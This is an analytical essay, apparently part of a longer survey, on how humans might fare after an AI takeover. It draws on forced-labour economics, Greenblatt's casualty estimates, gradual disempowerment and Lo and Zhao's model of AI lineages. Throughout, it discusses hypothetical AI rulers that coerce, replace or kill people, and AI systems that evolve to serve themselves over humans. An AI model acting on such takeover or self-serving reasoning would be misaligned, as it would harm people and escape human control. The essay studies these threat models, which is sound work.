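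Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that coerced workers can be well paid and still badly off. They cite research finding that forced labourers often have incomes close to those of comparable free workers. So even if Thompson is right that an AI would feed its workers well and treat their illnesses, their lives might still be intolerable.

The two models conflict more directly on education. Thompson's slave owner teaches people whatever makes them more productive. In the other model, workers have a reason to avoid learning skills that are useful mainly to their master, because becoming more useful brings more coercion. They may even gain by sabotaging the master's equipment. They would prefer to learn skills that are valuable elsewhere, but under a single ruler they would have nowhere else to use them.

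Most of these results depend on the employer being unable to see how hard people work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if the employer could dictate the level of effort, the amount of coercion would depend only on how much coercion costs, not on the value of the output or the worker's alternatives. No plantation owner came close to this case, but an AI that watched every worker all the time would. Automated guards and surveillance would probably also make coercion cheap. The history of forced labour may therefore understate how much force an AI would use on workers it wanted.

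### Scarce labour and closed exits

Forced labour has been common in some places and times and rare in others. In *The Causes of Slavery*, a 1969 paper published in 1970, the economist Evsey Domar revived the old explanation that masters coerce workers when workers are scarce. He argued that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but never all three. If anyone can start a farm, a landowner has to pay a labourer at least what the labourer could earn alone, which leaves nothing for the landowner. Giving all the land to the landowners doesn't solve this, because they then bid against each other for the few workers. Landowners can live off other people's work only if those people are not allowed to leave.

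Domar's main example is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state needed a large army and paid its soldiers with estates. But an estate was worth little without peasants, and peasants were leaving for newly conquered land in the east and south-east. The greatest lords attracted peasants with privileges and protection. Smaller landholders could not compete, so they pressed for limits on peasants' movement, which the government gradually imposed.

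This resembles Thompson's second setting but ends differently. Competition between masters helped the peasants for a while, until the losing masters got the state to end it. AIs bidding against each other for human workers would have the same reason to agree to stop.

Domar admitted that a scarcity of workers does not produce serfdom on its own, since a government must also be willing to enforce it. England does not fit his hypothesis well. The Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, made workers very scarce, but serfdom did not return. He guessed that landowners could not agree on a policy because they had lost different shares of their peasants, and those who had lost most would have wanted peasants to be free to move. A single AI ruler would not have this problem, because it would be both the landowner and the government.

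Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another explanation. A labour shortage raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable, but it also raises what they could earn if they escaped, which makes coercion less profitable. The second effect may have been stronger in western Europe after the plague. In eastern Europe, workers had few towns to run to and western buyers wanted the region's grain, so landlords tightened their control.

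*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) tested this on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a tax register from 1757. All the villages were under the same government, so political differences between countries could not explain the results. Landlords demanded more forced labour where workers were scarcer relative to land, though the effect was moderate. The study also found evidence that weak towns helped keep serfdom strong, because serfs had few other ways to make a living. As in Russia, serfs were not free to leave. Landlords restricted migration and marriage, and the crown prohibited landlords from competing for one another's serfs.

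Having somewhere else to go would probably still matter under an AI ruler, at least if it could not watch everyone. Under a single AI there would be no free towns to flee to, which is the situation that leads to the most coercion. Several AIs would not necessarily be better. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a runaway may end up with another coercive employer, and the more force other employers use, the less anyone gains by running. Flight would protect people only if some AI or surviving free community would treat them clearly better.

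Scarcity is the part of the comparison least likely to last, because an AI might be able to manufacture workers, which landlords could not do. Domar also argued that when a population grows and labour becomes plentiful, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave. Owning people then has no advantage, land becomes the valuable asset, and the slaves go free, "provided they stay poor". Robots could make human labour just as cheap, but an AI might not need it, whereas poor free labourers could still sell their work to landowners who did.

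### If machines could take people's place

The ruler in Thompson's model cannot replace its subjects. It can buy from them, tax them or rob them, but it has no other use for the land and energy they live on. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, arguing that the AI's computing power would be better spent on harder problems than mining zinc. But the AI would also have to compare human miners with mining robots, not just with its own computing power.

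Suppose machines using the same land and energy would yield 50 in each period after upkeep. In the earlier example, with δ at 0.9, taxing people is worth 400. Replacing them with machines is worth 50/(1 − 0.9), or 500, if switching costs nothing. The table shows the value of each choice for more and less patient rulers.

| Discount factor | Taxing people | Taking everything | Replacing people with machines |
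|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 120 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 145 | 500 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 595 | 5,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend on them. If switching is free, the AI gains more by replacing people than by taxing them whenever machines yield more than T, however patient it is. Machines can be the better choice even if they produce less than people do. If people make 100 in each period and keep 60, the ruler gets 40, so it would do better with machines that yield 50. People could try to compete by giving up more than 40, but only until they had too little left to live on.

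In practice, the AI would have to pay to build the machines. In the example, replacing people brings in 10 more per period than taxing them, so the switch is worthwhile if it costs less than 100 at δ = 0.9, or less than 1,000 at δ = 0.99. Greater patience therefore makes the AI more willing to invest in doing without people, whereas in Thompson's model it protects them from robbery.

An AI that expected to replace people soon might still treat them well in the meantime. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the machines will be ready in two periods. If the AI takes everything now, it gets 100 now and 5 in the next period, worth 104.5. If it taxes now and takes everything in the next period, it gets 40 now and 100 then, worth 130. The second plan is better whenever δ is above the same threshold of 0.63. A patient ruler would therefore keep taxing until the last period before the machines arrived, and take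 everything then.

Domar examined a medieval parallel, asking whether sheep farming had saved English peasants from a return to serfdom after the Black Death. Sheep farming needs a lot of land and few workers, so it could have made their labour less valuable. The figures did not support this, since legal exports of English wool fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. Sheep farming did spread in the sixteenth century, displacing crops and people. Most English peasants were free by then, but freedom did not give them a secure claim to the land.

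Thompson concedes that a self-sufficient AI would not rely on human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them through side effects such as pollution. People might then be able to pay it to do less damage. But they would probably have nothing to pay with, because the AI he describes has no interest in anything they own. If it did want their land, it could use it without them.

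An AI ruler might also replace human workers one job at a time. If it had robot miners but no robot electricians, it would have reason to protect the electricians, the people who feed and train them, and perhaps the families they would refuse to work without. It would not have the same reason to protect human miners. Olson's idea applies to a whole population only while the ruler's income depends on nearly all of it.

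## The view that humans would be kept alive without being needed

An AI whose income no longer depended on human work would have no economic reason to keep people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would then die. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that much of humanity might well survive, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. Human labour plays almost no part in his argument.

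Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) sets out the view that humans would be kept alive without being needed. It agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if AIs held all power, cared nothing for people and had no outside reason to keep them alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. It disagrees with them about how likely an AI is to have some small reason to keep people alive, and whether a small reason would be enough.

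### What sparing people would cost

Keeping people alive would set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion, so that it reached fewer galaxies. The food and energy people would use afterwards hardly matter. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. For comparison, a billionth of the world's annual economic output is a little over $100,000.

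In the forum discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he describes how an AI could keep humans alive. It would build up industry at full speed until it could make shelters for everyone, then move people into them, slowing down if environmental damage threatened those still outside. Afterwards it would finish the expansion. Keeping the Earth livable by doing more of the building in space would mean a longer delay, which he guesses would be less than a year and at most three. He still counts this as a loss of roughly a billionth of the AI's potential resources. The option that uses the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth, is to scan people's brains and keep them only as *uploads*, digital copies of their minds that run on computers.

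Whatever people received later would take an even smaller share of the AI's resources. Greenblatt estimates that giving humanity a whole star after a few decades would take far less than one part in a hundred billion billion. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 forum post, gives a consistent figure of about four billion reachable galaxies, which would contain 400 billion billion stars at a hundred billion each. Sparing people would take the most resources in the first months or years, when they are in the way.

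### Why an AI might bother

The AI might itself care a little about people. Greenblatt points out that humans give some weight to the wishes of weaker creatures, although they weren't designed to, and he expects AI systems to pick up a small preference of this kind even if companies do no more alignment work than is commercially useful. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing could be one cause. As a comparison, it says most people would not want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources.

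Several commenters replied that humans are a single example, and that minds that developed differently would probably want different things. One added that if AIs reliably came to respect the wishes of existing beings, the alignment problem would be 90 per cent solved. Greenblatt's claim is weaker, since he has in mind an AI that overthrows humanity and then spends a billionth of its wealth on the survivors.

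The AI might instead spare people because others would reward it for doing so. As it expanded, it might meet aliens who cared whether humans were alive. It might also engage in *acausal trade*, a bargain between parties who can never communicate. Each works out what the other would want and does some of it, expecting the other to reason the same way. If quantum physics produces other branches of the universe, the AI's partners could be humans in those branches who built an AI that served them. Similarly, the AI might treat humans well because it cannot rule out that it is in a simulation whose owners will reward it for that.

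Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 per cent of his optimism about slight concern to such deals and 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences. He admits that the deals depend on the AI taking this sort of reasoning seriously, which isn't obvious, and that other beings might have better uses for their wealth. But only a tiny fraction of those beings would need to pay.

There is no evidence that such buyers exist, and if they do, they may not want what people want. A commenter on the forum suggested that some buyers would prefer a stored, untouched copy of humanity to a population that had lived in poor conditions for a long time, while others would want a pleasant zoo designed partly for their own purposes. Since the AI would not yet know who the buyers were, it might store scans of everyone to suit as many of them as possible. Greenblatt replied that he would be surprised if the highest bidder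 wanted something that people regard as nearly as bad as death.

The AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) discusses a more practical incentive. If AIs could own property, the argument goes, they would not kill or rob humans, because that would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them. An AI that saw others rob humans might fear that it would be next. This incentive could protect humans where many AIs need to trust one another. It offers little protection under a single ruler, which has nobody to reassure, or after a takeover in which the AIs have already ignored human law. The episode also discusses the British settlers in Tasmania, a difficult precedent for the argument because they took the island from its inhabitants and went on respecting one another's titles to the land.

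### The estimate step by step

All of Greenblatt's figures assume that a takeover has happened. They are guesses, and he calls the post "pretty low-effort notes". He begins with deaths from industrial expansion:

1. There is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, from either source.
2. There is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation isn't enough. This leaves 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motivation exists and suffices.
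3. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that the motivation is large, which he takes to mean more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A large motivation would usually overcome whatever defeats a small one, so he lowers the 20 per cent to 15. The result is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72.
4. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial growth at all, which improves people's chances a little more.

He concludes that expansion has about a 25 per cent chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. He then adds two other dangers.

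| Danger | Chance that a large fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people or drastically alter them | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover assume that expansion does not cause extinction. The last column adds up to 24 per cent, or slightly less if the dangers overlap, and he rounds it to 25. He estimates that an average of 35 per cent of people die in the remaining 75 per cent of cases. That adds about 26 percentage points (0.75 × 0.35), bringing the expected share of people who die to around 50 per cent. Because this figure averages very different outcomes, it does not mean that half of humanity would die in a typical takeover.

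The second danger is that an AI, because its training involves humans so heavily, might end up with strong preferences about what people should be like and remake them accordingly. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, since an AI that thought about its goals would probably settle on something less tied to the people alive today. He also mentions that someone might mistreat humans to threaten those who care about them, and that this treatment could be worse than death.

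Greenblatt is least sure how many people would die in the takeover itself, which could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI would have more reason to kill, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill more people. But an AI might want to keep human allies for a while. Greenblatt was also partly persuaded by the fact that human coups usually kill a small share of the population. Commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI would not. He answered that rulers of countries rich in minerals need very few of their citizens, yet coups there are often surprisingly bloodless. His reply is fair as far as labour is concerned, but such rulers also have to sell their minerals to foreigners, who may impose sanctions after a massacre, whereas an AI that had taken over the whole world would have no foreign customers.

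Greenblatt uses "death" broadly. It includes altering people without their informed consent in ways they would find as bad as death, or that turn them into someone very different, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. It also includes uploading people against their will, unless they would accept this on reflection. People who agree to become uploads count as alive, even without bodies. "Extinction" means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover. His 50 per cent estimate therefore covers more than biological death.

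### How much depends on the first step

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog accepted most of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, with about 1 per cent from preferences acquired in training, 1 per cent from deals with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10 per cent from aliens. The commenter argued that developers who could make an AI care about actual people would probably have prevented the takeover as well, and that otherwise any concern the AI had would most likely lead it to create crude simulated humans who praised it all day.

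If the third step uses 12.5 per cent instead of 85, an AI would be motivated enough to keep humans alive only about one time in ten, so industrial expansion would kill most people in nearly every takeover. The reader and Greenblatt disagree about what an AI would want, and neither has much evidence. They largely agree on how much an AI would have to give up to keep humans alive.

Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic in the forum discussion. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend one ten-billionth of its resources on humans at 35 per cent. He put the chance that deals would provide enough incentive at 75 per cent, provided that AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84 per cent, almost the same as his original 85. But he grants that they are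 linked, since a universe in which kindness comes easily would contain both kinder AIs and kinder aliens. This link lowers the combined figure, as do the provisos. He raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 per cent, and left the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent.

Soares replied that he and Greenblatt agree on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and at best leave people in something like a zoo. He still expects any weak preference the AI has about humans to become distorted. He thinks sales to aliens are too specific an outcome to deserve a high probability, and that most versions involve a stage that ordinary people would call death.

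A later critic of Greenblatt expects about 89 per cent of people to die if there is a takeover, mostly because the AI kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. The critic thinks outcomes where around half of humanity dies are unlikely, and draws a comparison with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This comparison is weak evidence because an AI, unlike a crash, can choose whom to spare. The critic argues more convincingly that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and that an AI that had been willing to tolerate them might then exterminate them. Greenblatt's claim that a rescue would take few resources assumes that billions of people go into the shelters within a month or so, either willingly or because the AI is strong enough to make them.

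### When slight concern is not enough

Even an AI that preferred a world with humans in it might not give anything up for them. One commenter compared such an AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the budget on apples. If saving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy, the AI would compare that with what else it could do with a hundred billion stars, and a slight liking for humans would probably not be enough to make it save them.

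An AI could place some value on every human life and still let everyone die, as an example from the sceptical reader on Redwood Research's blog shows. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 point, a star in human hands as a gain of 10, and a star in its own hands as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would lose it 8 billion points, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid doing so. The reader presents this as an AI that would spare people but give them nothing beyond what they needed to live. But a trillionth of the 400 billion billion stars in reach is 400 million stars. If keeping people alive took even that many, this AI would let them all die.

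Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, which would lead an AI to devote a billionth of its resources to people even after learning how much it had. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not do this, but humans often care about other things. He thinks even fairly strict utilitarians would not kill everyone on Earth to obtain an extra galaxy. The commenter answered that this describes people and committees well but describes AI systems trained by trial and error poorly. A second commenter thought such indifference to scale would cripple an advanced mind in other ways. The small fraction of resources needed to keep humans alive cannot settle this, because an AI might not base its decision on fractions.

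Greenblatt lists impatience among the other ways in which slight concern could fail. He says his argument weakens if the AI would lose much more than one part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. The argument therefore requires an extraordinarily patient AI. An AI that discounted the future by only 1 per cent a year would lose about one part in 1,200 by getting everything a month later. That is more than 800,000 times a billionth, and only concern that Greenblatt would call large could justify it. He replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of the reward comes later, and more likely to accept a deal from humans. Patience protects people from a selfish ruler here, as it does in Thompson's model, but the ruler has to be far more patient.

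Competition could have the same effect. Christiano warns that in a conflict between AIs, one that stopped to build shelters for humans might lose a large share of its eventual resources to the others. It would not help much if some AIs did not seek to expand quickly, because the rest would do so unless someone stopped them.

An AI that slightly preferred to keep humans alive might also never get round to doing so. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely do a good job of meeting very minor goals unrelated to their other work, even when those goals would take very few resources, because organising the effort takes more work than the goal seems worth. He considers it plausible but unlikely that an AI would know it had this preference and still fail to act on it. An AI already reorganising the entire planet might find one more task easier than a human company would.

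An AI that cared about humans but did not favour them over other animals would have more to protect. One commenter noted that protecting whales and chimpanzees as well would mean preserving whole ecosystems, which is much harder than housing people. Greenblatt accepts the point, though he thinks an AI would more naturally care about humans.

### Why being useless might protect people

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people the AI kept alive would probably live well because it had no use for them. According to the post, factory-farmed animals, conquered peoples and the lower classes suffer as a side effect of what others extract from them. A mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from humans, so it would not have that reason to make their lives worse. This answers MIRI's picture of human farms as long as the AI doesn't want something that only humans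 can provide.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's forced labourers suffer more coercion the more their work is worth. People whose work is worth nothing would not suffer this coercion at all, but they would also lose the protection that Thompson's taxpayers have and depend entirely on the AI's slight concern for them.

The post accepts this and calls minimal alignment a necessary assumption. One commenter there called the result a fragile balance, because humans would die out if the AI valued them slightly less than the other uses of their resources, and would have some real power if it valued them slightly more. Another commenter pointed to the many species and indigenous peoples that humans have failed to protect. Someone replied that people do spend something on endangered animals and historic objects, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be plenty. That is true, although a species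 in a conservation programme has no say in what the programme preserves.

Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. He argues that robots make better workers than slaves do, and that a superintelligence that did want something from people would have subtler ways to get it, such as drugs that make them happy, manipulation, brainwashing and exploiting their weaknesses. Work obtained in these ways would not be coerced labour as defined here, since it would not require threats, but the workers would be no freer to overrule the AI than coerced workers would be.

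Van Belle thinks an AI would have little reason to treat humans harshly in other ways. He argues that revenge achieves nothing, and that an AI could get energy and computing equipment more easily in space than by taking them from people. He expects some limits on human freedom, perhaps to reduce pollution or prevent wars, and remarks that every government imposes them. He rates seven of Tegmark's scenarios by how good they would be for humans.

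| Scenario | What happens to people | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian or egalitarian utopia | They live peacefully alongside AI | Very good |
| Protector god | AI helps them, possibly without their noticing | Very good |
| Benevolent dictator | AI governs them for their own benefit | Good |
| Descendants | AI looks after them as children look after parents | Good |
| Enslaved god | AI carries out the wishes of a human elite | Good or bad |
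| Zookeeper | AI keeps some of them alive and cares for them to an extent | Very bad |
| Conquerors | AI kills them all | Horrible |

Van Belle also suggests that a superintelligence might find it trivial, and even fun, to set up a "zoo" or Garden of Eden where people live happily. The zookeeper's bad rating therefore seems to reflect how many people it keeps and how well it looks after them.

He gives several moral reasons why an AI might be generous. It might treat humans well in the hope that its own more powerful successors would treat it well. It might preserve them in case they have qualities it cannot recreate, or because it is safer to assume that a creature can suffer. He rates his confidence in each principle as high, but says that no empirical evidence supports them. They also apply only to an AI that is sentient and acts on moral beliefs, which he assumes from the start. Greenblatt's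 argument requires only that an AI has a weak preference for keeping humans alive and can satisfy it with very few resources.

### Shelters, reserves and uploads

These arguments imply very different lives for the humans who are kept alive. On Greenblatt's account, the AI might boil the oceans and destroy all other life while people stayed in shelters. They would not have to work, but the AI would have moved them there, presumably by force if they refused, and they could not go home. A more generous AI would leave the Earth habitable and expand elsewhere, making the planet a kind of reserve.

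*Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, lists other possibilities. An AI might keep about a thousand people on a space station forever. It might put a thousand in a bunker while its industry overheated the Earth, then let their descendants repopulate the planet. It might also freeze everyone and thaw them once the Earth had cooled. In milder versions, nobody dies and living standards rise quickly, but the AI stops people from building a rival or settling space, either through mass surveillance or with little interference.

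A thousand survivors would be enough to avoid extinction in Greenblatt's sense, even if nearly all of the world's eight billion people had died. Any one person's chance of surviving could therefore be far lower than the 75 per cent he gives for humanity. One respondent to the polls doubted that any of the harsher arrangements would last, since people who are powerless, worthless and in the way tend to end up dead. The polls' author replied that humans show a little kindness to many species that are small obstacles to them.

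Uploading raises the question of whether the people copied have survived. Greenblatt agrees that someone stored as a copy that is never run is effectively dead, but he expects an AI that made copies to run them, because doing so would take so few resources. Others doubt that people could meaningfully consent to being uploaded. If an AI offered them a choice between death, a bare life in a shelter, and an upload with a thousand times the standard of living, most might choose the upload without having had much of a choice. Another commenter thinks that many people, particularly those who believe in an afterlife, would prefer an ordinary death to being copied and traded to aliens.

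The proposal that would take the fewest resources comes from the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. An AI could keep only human genetic data and an archive of the internet, then grow new humans when convenient and raise them in a society of AIs pretending to be people. Everyone alive at the time of the takeover would be dead, but humanity would still have a future.

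## The view that humans would come to depend on the systems that rule them

People living in an AI's shelters after a takeover would rely on it for their food and air. People might also come to depend on AI systems before a takeover, while still nominally in charge, and find out only later that they could not overrule the systems. An AI might also depend on people, and some writers hope that it would then treat them well. In either case, it matters a great deal which side could withdraw and what that side would lose.

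### Systems that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing it. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve human needs fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies or choosing what to buy. The paper gives more weight to the fact that these systems cannot function without people, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to.

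Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas, mostly working for their own benefit, keep the supply going, and because the customer works too and can pay for it. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States economy, and the share that goes to workers has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. An economy like this has to keep most people alive and reasonably skilled, whether or not anyone running it cares about them. If AI did the work instead, workers would by default stop being paid and could no longer buy the coffee.

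Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so one that ruined the community that held it tended to die out with that community. An ideology that AI systems passed among themselves could do people far more harm and still survive. States have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials.

These safeguards could be lost without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which leaves fewer skilled people and strengthens the case for using AI. People may get no warning from their wages, which in a simplified projection in the paper rise while people do the tasks that AI cannot yet do, and then collapse before automation is complete.

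Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the relative kind, people grow richer but control less and less of what happens, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the absolute kind, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms. Entertainment might still be plentiful, because it requires mostly cognitive work, which would be cheap, and little land. The paper compares these people to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

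If people had no wages, a government could tax the profits of AI and share out the proceeds, but this could deepen their dependence. Citizens would rely for their income on the goodwill of a state that no longer depended on their taxes and was under the same pressure as businesses to replace them.

All this is economic reasoning supported by historical analogy, since no society has yet stopped needing its people. The strongest objection is that if every AI did what its owner wanted, the owners could presumably tell their systems to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who held back would lose out to competitors, so obedient AI is not enough to prevent it. This is convincing for a single company but less so for governments, which can sometimes agree on rules that bind everyone. However, Kulveit and colleagues also argue that companies made rich by AI would use their wealth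 to influence those rules.

A general strike today would stop the economy within days, but late in this process it would stop nothing, and the strikers would lose whatever income they still had. The systems could stop serving people without anyone deciding that they should, because farms and shops would stop supplying customers who could not pay.

### Reliance that feeds on itself

People can be unneeded by an economy without depending on it. The wider economy may have no use for a subsistence farmer, for example, but she can feed herself without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose that kind of independence.

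AI systems first write emails and handle office routine. Later they run projects, then whole departments, then supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each step looks sensible and saves time or money, but it also makes business faster and more complicated, so that only more AI can keep pace. Meanwhile people lose the skills they would need to take back control. Eventually switching off the AI systems would be like switching off a country's power grid, which is possible in principle but would do immense damage. The problem is worse for armed forces, because a country that removed AI from its military would be at the mercy of those that had not.

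Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes an older warning that humanity might drift into depending on machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". His example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop shows how gentle the drift could be. The most literal car stops at once, in the middle of the motorway. A more sensible one pulls over at the first safe place. A third drives to a rest stop, guessing that the passenger wants a toilet. The last stops at the gym without being told to, because it has worked out that the passenger needs exercise. Each improvement may leave the passenger better off, but the last car decides for the passenger where to go and when to stop.

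*When Autonomy Breaks* explains why people would accept dependence even on an AI that had their interests at heart. Someone who insists on deciding for themselves will make worse decisions than they would with the AI, and the gap widens as the AI improves. So far people seem to keep some decisions for themselves. The paper cites research in which users were willing to rely on a chatbot for advice about property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not about divorce. Among users of Replika, a companion chatbot, one reported working through everything from trivial to complex problems with it, while others consulted it only when little was at stake. These findings show the limits people set at one moment, and are only weak evidence of whether those limits will last.

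Individuals can still stop using AI, and at this stage a society could too. But stopping is easiest early on, when people have the least reason to do it. By the time they had a serious complaint about the systems they depended on, they might have no alternative to them.

The systems might also stop supporting people without any intent to harm them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of early writing about evolving machines, recounts E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground and a global Machine meets all their physical needs. The Machine repairs itself until its repair apparatus breaks down, and the world ends for people who have forgotten how to cope without it. In John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), a machine that has cared for a human-like race sees that they have lost their intelligence and their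 ability to look after themselves, so it leaves the planet to let them learn to live without it.

### Butler's hope and his second thoughts

Samuel Butler at first expected machines to be kind to people because machines would need them. In an 1863 letter, he suggested that people might be better off as domesticated animals than in their wild state. According to Taylor and Dorin, an 1865 letter treated machines as extensions of the human body that could improve the species. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he had come to fear that machines would live on humanity as parasites.

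In *Erewhon*, machines live as parasites on people through the market. People profit from better machines, so they put enormous effort into helping machines multiply and improve, each believing it is in their own interest. Machines also make strong and weak people more nearly equal, which removes the pressure that kept human bodies fit, and Butler worried that the body might shrink to a vestige. In this account, people remain necessary to the machines for as long as they last, but they don't benefit from it.

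In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", rebel robots surround the last people in a factory. The people have only one thing to bargain with, the secret formula for the living material used to make new robots. Without it the robots will die out. However, the formula is written on paper, which the robots could seize.

An AI that needs people has a reason to treat them well only if good treatment gets it something that bad treatment would not. A recent mathematical model makes this condition precise.

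### A model of mutual dependence

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, financial economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, start from Butler's sentence about kind machines and ask when natural selection would favour AI that benefits people. Their model does not require any AI to want anything. The kinds of AI that leave more copies than others become common.

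The unit of the model is a *lineage*, a family of AI copies that share software and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year. In each generation, a copy either serves people, which uses up part of its resources, or uses all of them to make more copies of itself. Each lineage has a typical share of copies that serve people, f, which it passes on to the next generation.

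Now and then a shock hits every copy in a lineage at once. It might be a flaw in their shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Copies then survive only if someone restores them. People can do this, and the lineage may have some ability to do it alone. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- p is the chance of a shock in each generation.
- c is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by serving people.
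- m is the number of successors that a selfish copy leaves in a normal generation.
- H is the number of successors a copy gains after a shock if people restore it.
- A is the number it gets after a shock through the lineage's own repairs.
- B is a reward that people may give in normal times, as a fraction of m.
- s is the accuracy with which people direct their help. A copy that serves people receives it with probability s, and a selfish copy with probability 1 − s.

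The difference between those two probabilities, 2s − 1, is r. It is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0 if they help everyone alike. The average number of successors is then:

| What the copy does | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Serves people | sH + A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Serves itself | (1 − s)H + A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

Growth compounds, so one terrible generation can undo many good ones. The lineage that wins in the long run is therefore the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

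p log[(1 − s)H + A + f r H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 + (1 − s)B + f(rB − c))].

Lo and Zhao find the value of f that makes this as large as possible. If people help all copies alike, it is zero. Copies that serve people may make humanity larger and better able to repair machines, but selfish lineages enjoy that benefit too, and they haven't paid for it. If people give rewards that cover the cost of service, so that rB is at least c, the best share is 1. Between these extremes it is

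f = p(1 + (1 − s)B)/(c − rB) − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(A/H)/r,

or the nearest end of the range if this comes out below 0 or above 1.

The first term is the value of service as insurance. A lineage gives up some growth in good times so that people will rescue it in bad times. The second term is the help that reaches selfish copies by mistake, and the third is the lineage's ability to rescue itself. Both make the insurance less valuable.

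### The model in numbers

Suppose a shock comes in one generation out of twenty (p = 0.05) and serving people uses a tenth of a copy's resources (c = 0.10). Suppose also that people offer no rewards, never misdirect their help, and are the only source of repairs, with m = 2 and H = 1. A lineage that never serves people doubles in each normal generation and dies out in the first shock. One that always serves them grows by a factor of 1.8 in each normal generation and stays the same size in a shock. One that serves them half the time grows by a factor of 1.9 and loses half its copies in a shock.

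The average logarithm of growth is 0.558 for the lineage that always serves and 0.575 for the one that serves half the time, so after a hundred generations the second lineage will typically be about five times as large. No other share does better than half. In this simple case the formula reduces to p/c, which is 0.5. Selection therefore favours AI that ignores people half the time, even with perfect human judgement and no means of self-repair.

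The share of copies that serve people falls as AI learns to look after itself. Each cell below gives that share for the same p and c.

| Self-repair relative to human help (A/H) | People always right (s = 1) | Right 90% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

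Service disappears once self-repair is about 53 per cent as good as human help, even if people never misjudge an AI. If shocks come in only one generation out of fifty, service disappears at about 20 per cent. So the AI loses any reason to benefit people while it still gains a good deal from their help.

Some service may also be too little. Lo and Zhao write human population growth as

n + E[fG − (1 − f)D],

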